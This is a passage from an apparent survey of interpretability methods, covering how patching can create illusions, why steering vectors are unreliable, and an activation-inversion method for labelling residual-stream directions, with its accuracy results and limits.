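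*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because they do not affect later layers, while others activate pathways that the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how common the patching illusion is in practice.

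Unlike patching, steering adds a fixed amount of v whatever the text, so a dormant direction can change the output without a disconnected part to supply variation. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt in Llama 2-7B-Chat. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly, so success with one of them does not show that it is the direction the model uses. Comparison with random directions scaled to cause the same change in output rules out a general disturbance, but it does not show which of several effective directions the model uses.

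### Labels from text that activates a direction

After cleaning and testing a direction, a researcher still has to name it, usually by looking for text that activates it strongly. But a plausible label is easy to find for almost any direction, as the descriptions of features from untrained models showed.

In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text that produces an activation close to a given direction v in the original model. The reward is the highest cosine between v and the original model's activation at any of the last 16 tokens of the text. Anyone can check the result by running the original model on the text. For their evaluation of ordinary activations, the researchers subtracted the offset from both vectors.

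They tested the method on difference-of-means vectors for 334 known concepts. For each vector, a language model read eight generated texts and chose the concept from ten descriptions. It chose correctly for 95.8% of the vectors, compared with 61.4% when it read the most strongly activating passages from a corpus of 10 million tokens. Accuracy was 19.5% with texts from the untrained copy and 0% with texts generated for a different vector, so the correct choices depended on the vector.

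This is good evidence that the vectors contain their intended concepts, but it doesn't show that they contain little else. The judge's ten options were all concepts. A vector that mixed "medicine" with text length could still produce medical texts, and the judge would choose "medicine" because no option mentioned length. The reward also depends on a single token, so the texts may not show what the direction does across a whole passage.

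The method is weakest on structural features. It failed to activate about 11% of SAE features in eight attempts, and the failure rate was 29% for features for lists and tables but 0.1% for those for topics. Feature descriptions that a language model wrote from the generated texts covered 38% of the held-out passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. The generated texts were less varied than the corpus passages, so they could make a direction look narrower and more topical than it is. De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that a text can align closely with a direction and still suggest the wrong meaning.

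A stricter test would add structural descriptions, such as "a long prompt" or "an item in a list", to the options. It would also run the same procedure on random directions within the top principal components, to see how often the judge finds a convincing label there. The researcher would then write new texts that fit the label but not the format of the generated examples, and others that fit the format but not the label. If the coordinate changes with the format rather than the label, the label is wrong, even if it describes the generated examples well.
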